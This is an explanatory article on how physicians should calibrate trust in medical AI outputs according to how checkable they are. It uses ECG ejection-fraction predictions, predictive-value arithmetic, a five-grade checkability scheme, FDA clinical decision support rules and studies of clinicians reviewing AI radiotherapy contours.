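# How far physicians should trust AI results they cannot check by eye

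## What trust, reliance and accuracy mean for a medical AI tool

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) tools take in patient data, such as a scan, a health record or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and return a result that clinicians can use in deciding on care. Clinicians can check some of these results by eye, but they have to accept, reject or further test the others. Within a minute, a physician may see both a coloured outline of a kidney on a CT scan and a message that a patient's ECG suggests the heart is pumping weakly. The physician can compare the outline with the scan but cannot confirm the message by looking at the ECG.

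The kidney outline is an example of segmentation (or contouring), which means marking the outline of an organ or lesion on an image. The physician can check it without knowing how the software works. She scrolls through the scan slice by slice, compares the line with the edge of the kidney, and redraws it where it crosses into the liver. Such an output is checkable by eye, meaning that a competent clinician can judge whether it is correct by looking at the data it came from. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental imaging tools, makes the same point about bone outlines on X-rays, which mark the quantities a clinician would measure. In heart ultrasound, according to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, clinicians can inspect contours but cannot always verify a model that goes straight from raw video to a prediction.

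The ECG message is a diagnostic prediction, a statement that the patient has a condition now. (A prognostic prediction gives the probability of a later event, such as death within a year.) "Weak heart pump" here means that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, which is called a low ejection fraction. A physician who opens the tracing will see the rhythm and the rate, and may see the mark of an old heart attack, but she cannot reliably judge how strongly the heart pumps. *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*, a narrative review, rates the ordinary resting ECG a poor test for a weak left ventricle. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* states that the tracing carries information about the heart's structure that a human reader cannot extract.

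That is probably a little too strong for specialists. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Cardiology and Heart Surgery*, the hospital's account of its own ECG tool, EchoNext, describes a comparison with 13 cardiologists over 3,200 ECG readings. The target was structural heart disease, a wider category that includes valve disease. The cardiologists found 64% of the problems unaided and 69% with the tool's output, while the tool alone found 77%. So they saw something in the tracings, but apparently not enough to tell when the tool was right, or they would have matched it.

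To check the ECG message, the physician needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, because looking at the ECG again is not enough. Many AI outputs fall between the kidney outline and the ECG message in how easily a physician can check them by eye.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is acting on its output. *Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, adopts a version of a widely used definition by the researchers Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions, to use an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues point out in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*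 (2023) that workload and multitasking can push people into relying on a machine they do not much trust.

Trust also requires risk, according to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020). When users are already confident of the answer and do not depend on the AI, the question of trust does not arise. A physician who checks the kidney outline on every slice therefore barely trusts the software, because she uses it to save drawing time and signs off a line she has seen. She starts to trust it when she skips slices, whereas using the ECG message involves trust from the start.

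Some writers think "trust" is the wrong word. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) present Hatherley's argument that trust belongs to parties that can make commitments and answer for breaking them. An algorithm can do neither, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a bridge, without trusting it. Hanhart and Zohar take a milder view, treating trust in an algorithm as reliance with less checking. They think clinicians should reserve their trust for the people and institutions around the tool (the developer, the regulator, the hospital that bought it) and rely on each output only as much as validation supports. They accept that the disagreement may be only about words. Under either usage, regulatory clearance and a good published trial are reasons to trust a tool in general, but they do not establish that its output for a particular patient is correct.

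Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is for this task and this kind of patient. Jacovi and Miller propose a test for something close to it, in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure again. If people's trust does not change, it came from something other than the model's performance, perhaps the interface design. No hospital would degrade a working tool to run this test, but it is useful as a thought experiment. Trust in the kidney outline would drop the same day, because physicians could see the bad lines. If the ECG tool got worse, the screen would still show "positive" or "negative", and the physician would have no reason to trust it less.

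Over-reliance means acting on a tool's output more than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance means acting on it less. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, attributes them to over-trust, which produces automation bias, and under-trust, which produces systematic dismissal. *Beyond checking*, an article about students who use generative AI, applies a stricter definition to each output, under which accepting a faulty one can be over-reliance and rejecting a useful one can be under-reliance. Classifying a decision this way requires a reference standard, meaning the test, expert judgment or later outcome that counts as the truth. This definition is awkward for medicine because a physician can act reasonably on a wrong output, as when she orders an echocardiogram after a positive ECG message and finds a normal heart. When she cannot check results on the spot,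 it makes more sense to judge how she handles a long run of them than how any single one turned out.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem the system missed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Suppose an AI tool reports a negative ECG result for a breathless patient with swollen ankles, so the physician orders no echocardiogram. If the patient's heart is in fact weak, the physician has made an omission error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the bias as reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The bias can also occur when physicians are able to check the result by eye. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's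 wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, although a physician can see this irregular rhythm on the tracing.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from a record

Well-founded trust in the ECG message could come from either of two sources that Jacovi and Miller name and illustrate with doctors. One doctor earns what they call intrinsic trust by citing respectable studies for her claims, which lets the listener see that her reasoning is of the right kind. Another earns extrinsic trust through a record, such as a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations.

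Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reaches its result, and the process has to match what the user already regards as sound reasoning. The ECG message has trouble meeting the second condition even if engineers find a way to meet the first. Physicians have no dependable rules for reading a low ejection fraction off a tracing, so a physician who knew exactly which parts of the waveform drove the message would have little to compare them with. According to Jacovi and Miller, a user with no prior idea of what good reasoning looks like for a task will not gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model.

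Extrinsic trust, in their account, is trust in the evaluation. The model has to perform well, and the evaluation has to be sound, which means above all that the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on later. Even a long record is weak evidence if the patients were too different. The evidence can come from experts who vouch for the tool, from test sets with known answers, or from results after the tool goes into use.

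Clinicians want both an explanation of how an AI tool reasons and evidence that it is accurate. In a survey of acute-care staff in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a screening model. Displays of the model's reasoning helped the psychologists trust it in low-risk screening, but they also wanted continuing evaluation data. The viewpoint article *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) argues more generally that explanation gets clinicians to engage with a tool, but health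 systems decide whether to deploy it based on validation. This seems right for the ECG message, if only because the tool's record is nearly all a physician can judge it by.

Physicians need to know how to read a tool's accuracy record. In interviews by Kostick-Quenet and colleagues about a survival calculator for patients with implanted heart pumps, one physician said they would look for predictive values rather than sensitivity or specificity. The definitions of these measures support that preference.

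### The measures of accuracy

Every measure of accuracy compares the tool's results with a reference standard, which for a low ejection fraction is the echocardiogram. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Both start from whether the patient has the condition, which the physician does not know.

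A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct in a given population, and its negative predictive value is the share of its negative results that are correct. Both change with how common the condition is, even if the tool stays the same.

Many tools compute a score and then turn it into "positive" or "negative" at a cut-off. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, as sciencenews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* explains. The AUC takes no account of the cut-off, so tools with similar AUCs can differ widely in sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that they detect. Carter, Johnson and colleagues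 (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a tool for low ejection fraction on 13,960 patients at four American sites and found an AUC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 84.5%. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, the better of two models had a similar AUC of 0.925, but its sensitivity was 64.1%, which means it missed more than a third of patients with the condition at its cut-off.

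Probability calibration is how closely a tool's stated risks match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should have the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every probability would not change its AUC. Physicians may never see the probability, because American device rules currently restrict ECG tools of this type to a categorical answer, such as positive or negative, according to Carter and colleagues.

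### An invented ECG tool

Suppose a hospital has an ECG tool that detects low ejection fraction with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 85%. I chose these figures to keep the arithmetic simple, but they are realistic. Carter and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validation studies (tests on patients from places or periods not used to build the model), including theirs, and reported 86% and 79%.

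The hospital runs the invented tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 (3%) have a weak heart pump and 9,700 do not. The tool flags 255 (85%) of the 300 and misses the other 45. It correctly gives a negative result for 8,245 (85%) of the 9,700 and wrongly flags the other 1,455.

| Message from the invented tool | Weak heart pump | No weak heart pump | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 255 (true positives) | 1,455 (false alarms) | 1,710 |
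| Negative | 45 (missed) | 8,245 (true negatives) | 8,290 |
| All patients | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The rows give the predictive values. Of 1,710 positive messages, 255 (14.9%) are right, and of 8,290 negative messages, 8,245 (99.5%) are right. Most positive messages are wrong because the condition is rare, not because the invented tool is faulty. People without the condition outnumber people with it by 32 to one, so the 15% of them who get a false positive far outnumber the 85% of people with the condition who get a true positive.

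The real tool is similarly lopsided. In the study by Carter and colleagues, where 7.9% of patients had a low ejection fraction, a positive result was right 30.5% of the time and a negative one 98.4%. The exact numbers warrant some caution. Anumana, which markets the tool, paid for the study, although only Mayo Clinic had access to the data. The main figures also leave out 2,040 of the original 16,000 records because their ECGs failed quality checks. If every one of those counts as an error, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. The positive predictive value would still be low after allowing for these problems.

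Hanhart and Zohar hold that a high AUC entails nothing about whether a tool has classified a particular patient correctly. They are right about the AUC, but predictive value is more informative about an individual patient. If she resembles the 10,000 patients, 14.9% is a fair estimate of the chance that her positive message is correct. That estimate depends heavily on how closely she resembles them.

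For such a patient, a positive message from the invented tool raises the chance of a weak heart pump from 3% to about 15%, which may well justify an echocardiogram but does not establish a diagnosis. A negative message lowers the chance from 3% to about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of patients with a negative result do not have the condition. That figure is high mainly because 97% of these patients had no weak heart pump to begin with; a tool that printed "negative" for everybody would be right 97% of the time and detect no cases. The 45 people the invented tool misses are 15% of all those who have the condition. Carter and colleagues suggest using a negative result to put off an echocardiogram only when other clinical findings are absent.

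Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall performance than on knowing which cases it is likely to get right. They imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is more dependable on one recognisable kind of case. For the invented tool, the simplest way to identify the dependable cases is by the answer it gives. The tool is right for 85% of patients overall, but neither its positive nor its negative results are right 85% of the time. A physician with calibrated trust would mostly believe its negative results in patients without symptoms, and would expect about six in seven of its positive results to be wrong.

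## Sorting AI outputs by how they can be checked

A physician can check an AI-drawn kidney outline by looking at the scan, and an AI reading of an ECG by ordering an echocardiogram. Checking other outputs takes a biopsy or a five-year wait, and some can never be checked for an individual patient. If, before using a tool, a hospital sorts its outputs into five grades by how they can be checked, it knows what kind of evidence to ask for. It has to grade each output separately, because one product may outline an organ, measure it and use the measurement to predict the patient's risk of death.

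### Placing an output in a grade

To sort an AI output, the physician first writes it down as a claim about one patient. "Positive" is too vague to grade, but "this patient's ejection fraction is 40% or less" is either true or false. The physician then asks four questions in order and stops at the first yes.

1. Can a competent clinician tell whether the claim is right by looking at the data the tool used?
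2. Does the output point to something she can see in the data, even though looking will not settle the claim?
3. Could a separate test settle the claim now?
4. Will something that happens to the patient later settle it?

If every answer is no, nobody will ever settle the claim for this patient.

| Grade | Example | What settles the claim | What trust should rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settled by looking | The outline of a kidney on a CT scan | The scan itself | The physician's own inspection of the outline |
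| 2. Visible but not settled by looking | A lung nodule or mammogram lesion that software marks as suspicious | A biopsy or follow-up scans | Inspection to reject obvious errors, then the tool's measured accuracy on similar lesions |
| 3. Settled by another test now | A low ejection fraction predicted from an ECG; a tumour mutation predicted from a stained slide | An echocardiogram; genetic sequencing | Predictive values in similar patients until the test result arrives, then the test |
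| 4. Settled only by later events | Sepsis in the coming hours; breast cancer within five years | What happens to the patient | Follow-up of groups of similar patients |
| 5. Never settled for one patient | The benefit a patient would have had from a treatment she did not get | Nothing | Randomised trials that compare the treatments in groups |

A yes to the first question requires that the structure be visible and that competent clinicians who look at the same data mostly agree. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* describes a large dataset in which examiners sorted bone loss on dental X-rays into four categories. Every examiner could see the bone, but their agreement on the category, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.454 to 0.482.

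Whether an output can be checked by eye also depends on who is looking. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI fracture tool in two Danish emergency departments where physicians, medical students, trauma nurses and chiropractic staff all read X-rays. A radiologist may be able to tell from the X-ray whether the tool is right when a student cannot. It seems safest to classify an output by how the least experienced person who will act on it could check it. Equipment matters too. In a clinic that cannot get an echocardiogram, physicians can in practice check the ECG result only against what later happens to the patient.

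A lung nodule that AI has marked as suspicious needs particular care because the physician can check only part of the claim by eye. She can see whether the mark surrounds a nodule or a blood vessel, but she usually cannot see whether the nodule is cancer. Her trust in the label "suspicious" should depend on how often similar marked nodules have turned out to be cancer, though a correctly placed mark can easily make the label seem more credible.

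When another test can confirm or refute an AI result now, the result mainly helps to decide who gets the test. A tool can be wrong quite often and still do this well if the test is safe and cheap. It needs to be much more accurate if clinicians plan to use it instead of the test, for instance by choosing a cancer drug based on a predicted mutation without sequencing the tumour.

Physicians cannot check how much a treatment benefited an individual patient for a different reason, which is that they never see the outcome of the option not chosen. Suppose software recommends chemotherapy, the patient has it, and she is alive ten years later. She might have lived just as long without it, and there is no way to know. Some patients with a stable, long-lasting condition can try two drugs in turn, which comes close to an answer, but this is impossible with surgery or when the outcome is survival.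 A randomised trial can show that patients for whom the software predicts a large benefit do gain more, on average, than those for whom it predicts a small one, and physicians have to rely on that average when treating an individual patient.

### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

Suppose a tool estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within five years at 3%, and she develops it. The estimate may still be right, since about 3 in every 100 women with that estimate should develop cancer. A single outcome can prove an estimate wrong only if the estimate was 0% or 100%.

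A single outcome gives a little evidence about a risk estimate. If a rival tool had put her risk at 12%, her cancer would favour the rival's estimate by four to one, because cancer was four times as likely under that estimate. Had she stayed healthy, the outcome would have favoured the 3% estimate by only 97 to 88. Such evidence builds up slowly, over groups of patients.

The invented ECG tool shows how slowly a physician can learn from follow-up tests whether a tool works. A positive message from it means a 14.9% chance of a weak heart pump. If she sends ten such patients for echocardiograms, all ten hearts will be normal about one time in five even if the tool works exactly as described (0.851^10 ≈ 0.20), so that result would be weak evidence that the tool is broken. Twenty normal hearts in a row would happen only about 4% of the time and would be a fair reason for suspicion. Among 100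 such patients, she should expect about 15 weak hearts, though the count would usually vary by chance between 8 and 22.

Each echocardiogram in this example shows whether one patient has a weak heart, but not whether 14.9% was the right probability for her. Probabilities therefore always have to be tested on groups of patients, even when the condition itself is easy to confirm.

Choosing the group is difficult. Suppose half of the patients with positive messages are older people whose real chance is 25%, and the other half are younger people whose real chance is 5%. The average is 15%, so the invented tool's figure would look right for the whole group but be wrong for both age groups. Splitting the patients by age would reveal this, but smaller groups give noisier counts and take longer to fill. No group is both exactly like the patient and large enough to be precise, so the physician has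 to accept some mismatch.

### Negative results

Positive results are usually easier to check than negative ones because the tool can mark where it found something. In the fracture tool that Jul and colleagues studied, a positive result appears as a red box on a copy of the X-ray, and the clinician judges whether there is a break inside the box. A negative result is a copy without a box, so the clinician has to search the whole image to check it, as she would without the tool.

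Of the 56 clinicians who answered the survey, 54 agreed that the tool made them more confident when it detected a fracture. Only 32 agreed that it made them more confident in ruling out a fracture when it detected none, and 21 disagreed.

Jul and colleagues find this surprising, because developers typically design fracture tools for high sensitivity, even if that means more false alarms. Such a tool misses few fractures, so its negative results should be more trustworthy than its positive ones. The clinicians' attitude may still be reasonable, because they could inspect the positive results but could not easily inspect the negative ones. Whatever the tool's sensitivity, a negative result is also less reassuring when the patient's wrist is swollen and the clinician already expects a fracture. The survey measured how confident clinicians felt, not how often they were right, so it cannot show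 whether their doubts were justified.

Clinicians also have to distinguish a negative result from one that has not arrived. In the Danish departments, the AI result took 6 to 23 minutes to appear, and an X-ray that was already open did not update until the user closed and reopened it. A clinician who sees no red box should first check that the tool's marked copy of the image is there.

The invented ECG tool poses a different problem, because physicians cannot check either a positive or a negative message by looking at the tracing. If all 1,710 patients with positive messages have echocardiograms, the hospital will discover all 1,455 false alarms. But the 45 missed patients are among the 8,290 with negative messages, whom nobody has a reason to scan, and finding them would take about 184 echocardiograms per missed case. Physicians would see the tool's false alarms every day and almost never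 see its misses, so they would learn to distrust positive messages but learn very little about how far to trust negative ones.

Staff can find a tool's misses by checking patients regardless of what it reported. The Danish hospital does this for fractures. On weekdays, a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reviews all the emergency X-rays with an orthopaedic doctor at a conference, and staff contact patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

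Looking at an image again helps only if the image contains the answer. The dental review reports poor results for furcation defects, areas of bone loss where the roots of a tooth divide. One model had an F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with 1 as perfect) of 0.40 for these defects, against 0.88 for bone loss in general. Overlapping roots can hide the defect on a flat X-ray, so a dentist who looks again may miss it too. The review advises dentists to keep examining the tooth itself and not to treat a negative output as evidence that there is no defect. A dentist can see what a positive result refers to on the X-ray, but looking doesn't settle whether it is correct. Checking a negative result requires another test, so it makes sense to grade a tool's positive and negative results separately.

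### Outputs built in several steps

Some predictions are based on measurements that the physician can see. For example, a dental tool may outline the bone, find the line where the enamel meets the root, measure the distance between them and report a stage of periodontitis (gum disease that destroys the bone around teeth). A dentist can inspect and correct the bone outline, the enamel line and the distance, and so can catch a misplaced line before relying on the stage.

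Dentists cannot check the stage from the X-ray alone, because staging under the 2018 classification they use also depends on probing depth, tooth mobility, teeth already lost to the disease and other findings that no X-ray contains. The dental review concludes that such software reports a radiographic stage, which is only one input to the actual stage. Flat X-rays also tend to show less bone loss than three-dimensional scans do, so a dentist who confirms by eye that the line is in the right place on the image has not confirmed how much bone is left in the jaw.

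Physicians should grade every step of such a tool and give the final output the grade of the step that is hardest to check. They can therefore settle the stage now with another test, the dental examination. The same reasoning applies to a five-year risk calculated from a visible measurement. Correcting the measurement removes one source of error, but the formula that turns it into a risk still needs evidence from groups of patients.

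A single reply from a language model can contain outputs that differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. Suppose a model reads a patient's chart and writes a summary followed by a list of possible diagnoses. If the summary says the patient started a blood thinner in March, the physician can check that against the medication list. But if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the screen marks the omission. The omission works like a negative result, and she will find it only by reading the chart herself, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

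The physician cannot check the list of diagnoses in this way, because the chart does not contain the answer. A scan can quickly settle whether the patient has a blood clot in the lung, but an early neurological disease may take years to become apparent. The model may quote findings from the chart to support each diagnosis. The physician can check that the quotations are accurate, but she still has to judge whether the findings justify the diagnosis. On one theory, an explanation helps only when it lets the reader verify the answer. According to an issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, clinicians are turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output, and people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. They seem likely to miss errors in a fluent reply whose first half checks out.

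### How US law draws a similar line

Under American law, the regulation of medical software also depends on what a professional can review, although the dividing line is different. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that supports medical decisions as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria.

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as an ECG waveform.
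2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional, in the words of the statute as GovInfo publishes it, "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month. A commentary by the law firm Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), describes that earlier version as keeping many existing policies rather than shifting fundamentally towards deregulation.

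FDA holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific answer instead of options. But under a policy of enforcement discretion, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover software that gives a single risk score.

The examples in the FDA guidance can be set beside the five grades.

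| Output | Grade | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Structures identified or measured on a CT scan | Settled by looking, if the borders are clear | Device, because it analyses an image |
| Heart abnormality detected from an ECG waveform | Settled by another test now | Device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Sepsis alarm based on the patient's record | Settled only by later events | Device, because it gives a specific output for a time-critical decision |
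| Risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, based on clinical characteristics | Settled only by later events | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Ranked list of cancer drugs, with the studies behind it | Never settled for one patient | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |

The first criterion brings the kidney outline under the rules because the software analyses an image, even though the outline is very easy to check. The lung transplant estimate, which nobody can check for a year, can escape the rules in practice. The legal category depends on the kind of data and on what the software discloses, so it is a poor guide to how easily a physician can tell whether the output is right.

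Time pressure matters under the fourth criterion. FDA does not accept that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is critical and urgent, because she is unlikely to have enough time. It also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall under enforcement discretion, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. At a town hall in March, an FDA official explained that the 24-hour version leaves too little time to consider the basis, though not every 24-hour prediction fails the criterion for that reason (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

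FDA is concerned with the patient in front of the physician, who has to act before anyone knows the outcome. If ease of checking were all that mattered, the 24-hour prediction would seem to need less scrutiny than the ten-year one, because the hospital will know tomorrow whether it came true and can test hundreds of them within months, while a ten-year prediction takes ten years to check. But fast feedback only helps the hospital evaluate the tool over time, too late for the first patient the tool gets wrong.

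### Reviewing the basis and checking the answer

When software applies a written rule, reviewing the basis for its answer can be enough to check it. In one of FDA's examples, software warns a professional not to prescribe a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. She can confirm the asthma in the chart, read the rule and reach the same conclusion herself, so she will probably find any mistake the software made.

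Physicians cannot do this with a statistical prediction. FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and by marking missing or unexpected input values in the output. A physician who reads all this about the lung transplant estimate can spot a wrong input or notice that the studies included nobody like her patient, but she cannot work out whether the patient will be alive in a year.

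Reviewing the basis is therefore more like reading the tool's record than checking its answer, and it supports what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust.

The law's standard is still sensible for outputs that nobody can check. A physician who chooses between two cancer drugs without software cannot check her own answer either, and we can reasonably ask only that she know the evidence and think about it. FDA takes disclosure seriously. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the professional cannot see which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

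The criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the software enables a professional to do, and she may not do it. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations about what such testing should show. According to the same transcript, software built on a language model can qualify if it lets the professional sufficiently review the basis for its output. A list of diagnoses with well-chosen references might therefore qualify, although it still takes a test or time to confirm or rule out each diagnosis.

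If software counts as a device and FDA enforces the rules, the agency may have examined evidence of its performance before sale. A hospital cannot assume this review took place for software that falls outside the device definition or under enforcement discretion. A hospital that buys the lung transplant estimator should ask for everything on FDA's disclosure list and judge the evidence as strictly as it would for a regulated device, because its physicians will have no other way to tell whether to trust the estimates.

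## Checking results that can be seen: AI contours on scans

Unlike a physician using a lung transplant estimate, a radiotherapy team can inspect its software's results by eye, because every result is a line drawn on a scan. If this kind of checking works for any AI result, it should work for these contours.

Before radiotherapy, clinicians use a planning scan to outline the target, which is the tumour and any nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells. They also outline the healthy organs that the radiation could damage. Planning software shapes the dose around these outlines, so tumour left outside the target outline can get too little radiation, and bowel left outside the bowel outline can get too much.

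AI now draws many of these lines first. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds said they routinely used AI contouring, and most said it saved time. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine contouring products in 2023 on condition that a health professional reviews the contours before anyone uses them for treatment. Safety then depends heavily on how well that person checks them.

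### The checking procedure

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) divides the work into testing the software before use, which it calls commissioning, and checking every patient afterwards.

For commissioning, the College recommends at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including difficult ones, such as patients with metal implants, previous surgery or a very large or small body. The team compares the AI contours with reference contours that at least two clinicians have assessed or agreed on, works out how the differences would change the radiation dose, and inspects the contours by eye. It then records which patients and scans the software is suitable for, and lists the errors it found so that reviewers know what to look for.

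A 20-case test will expose a fault that affects most patients, but it can easily miss a rare one. If the software fails badly in one patient in 50, the test has about a two-in-three chance of including no failures (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The College accepts that commissioning can miss such failures and relies on the daily check to find them.

In the daily check, the clinician reviews each structure on every slice in all three planes (from above, from the side and from the front). The extra planes help because an outline can look right on every slice where it appears and still stop two slices short of the end of the organ. She also needs the right brightness and contrast settings, because changing them visibly shifts where the edge of a lung appears to be.

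She starts with the target and the organs close to it, where an error is most likely to affect treatment. Near the target, the dose can fall steeply over a few millimetres, so a small shift in a contour may expose healthy tissue to a much higher dose. The same shift on the far side of the organ may make no difference. The College advises editing a contour only if the change would affect the treatment plan.

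The College's list of common errors gives reviewers a starting point:

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring structures look alike on the scan | The outline takes in part of the windpipe, or leaves out gas in the bowel |
| The structure has no obvious end | The outline of the spinal cord or oesophagus is too long or too short |
| A tumour distorts the organ | A tumour in the chest pushes the oesophagus out of place |
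| Metal spoils the image | A hip replacement or dental work |
| The anatomy is unusual | A horseshoe kidney, a curved spine or an earlier bowel operation |
| The software processes the scan badly | Missing slices, holes or stray fragments |
| The structure is tiny | A small deviation on the optic nerve or the cochlea in the inner ear |

Some of these errors are hard to notice because AI contours usually have smooth edges and a plausible shape. These errors also differ from human mistakes, so the College treats reviewing as a separate skill from drawing, with its own training and protected time. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested whether staff would catch errors in an automated planning process. The staff who uploaded and approved the contours had no training in checking them, and they caught none of the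 errors at that step.

### Why a high overlap score can hide a dangerous error

Researchers and hospitals often summarise the accuracy of a contour with the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap. It is twice the volume that lies inside both outlines, divided by the sum of the two volumes:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both) / (volume of A + volume of B)

Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not touch score 0.

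Suppose an expert's outline of a bladder contains 200 cm³, and the AI's outline lies entirely inside it but contains only 196 cm³. The Dice score is 2 × 196 / (196 + 200), or 0.99, which looks excellent. The score is the same wherever the missing 4 cm³ are, but whether the outline is safe depends on their location. If the AI drew the whole outline slightly too tight, the missing volume is a layer about a quarter of a millimetre thick, which hardly matters. But if it is a single gap two centimetres long, two wide and one deep, and the tumour is in that part of the bladder wall, the plan may underdose the tumour.

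The Dice score also depends on the size of the structure. If the software shifts a cube 40 voxels wide (a voxel is the smallest box in a three-dimensional scan) by one voxel, the score is 0.975. The same shift in a cube four voxels wide gives 0.75. A hospital that required 0.90 for every organ would therefore accept larger contour shifts in the liver than in the optic nerve.

The Royal College of Radiologists says geometric scores like this are easy to calculate but have very limited clinical relevance, and that experts have not agreed on a passing mark. It recommends adding measures of distance and volume. The largest distance between two outlines would in principle reveal the bite in the bladder, but harmless differences can also produce large distances, such as when one outline of a lung follows the airways further than another. Recalculating the dose shows whether a known error matters,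 but a person still has to look at each patient's contours to find unexpected errors.

### How much of the error reviewers remove

This procedure assumes that a physician who looks at a wrong line will correct it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested that assumption on patients with bladder cancer at University Hospital Essen in Germany.

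The bladder changes shape as it fills, so in online adaptive radiotherapy the team scans the patient again at the treatment session and adapts the plan to that day's anatomy. Software carries the target outline over from an earlier scan, and a physician compares the two scans side by side and corrects the new outline.

The researchers screened 213 treatment sessions for places where two such algorithms put part of the target's edge more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 of these places close to fixed landmarks, such as the pubic bone, so they could work out where the edge belonged. Thirteen physicians then corrected outlines from both algorithms and from a third method that copied the old outline across. The physicians worked in three sessions, with the cases and methods in random order, and did not know which method had produced each outline.

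The 13 physicians and 13 stretches gave 169 comparisons between the two algorithms. In 151 of them (89%), the stretch that was further from the truth before correction was still further from it afterwards. The physicians had some sense of which drafts were worse, because they made the larger correction to the worse one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they did not move the line far enough.

On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an edge that started 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and one physician removed practically none. The abstract of *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* instead gives the average correction as between 16% and 50% of the error. By both accounts, at least half of the error typically remained after review.

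Experience helped a little. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with less, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four. A consensus of all the physicians' corrected outlines still contained about 62% of the error, because they had mostly corrected too little in the same direction. A second reviewer who starts from the same draft may therefore add less protection than a hospital expects.

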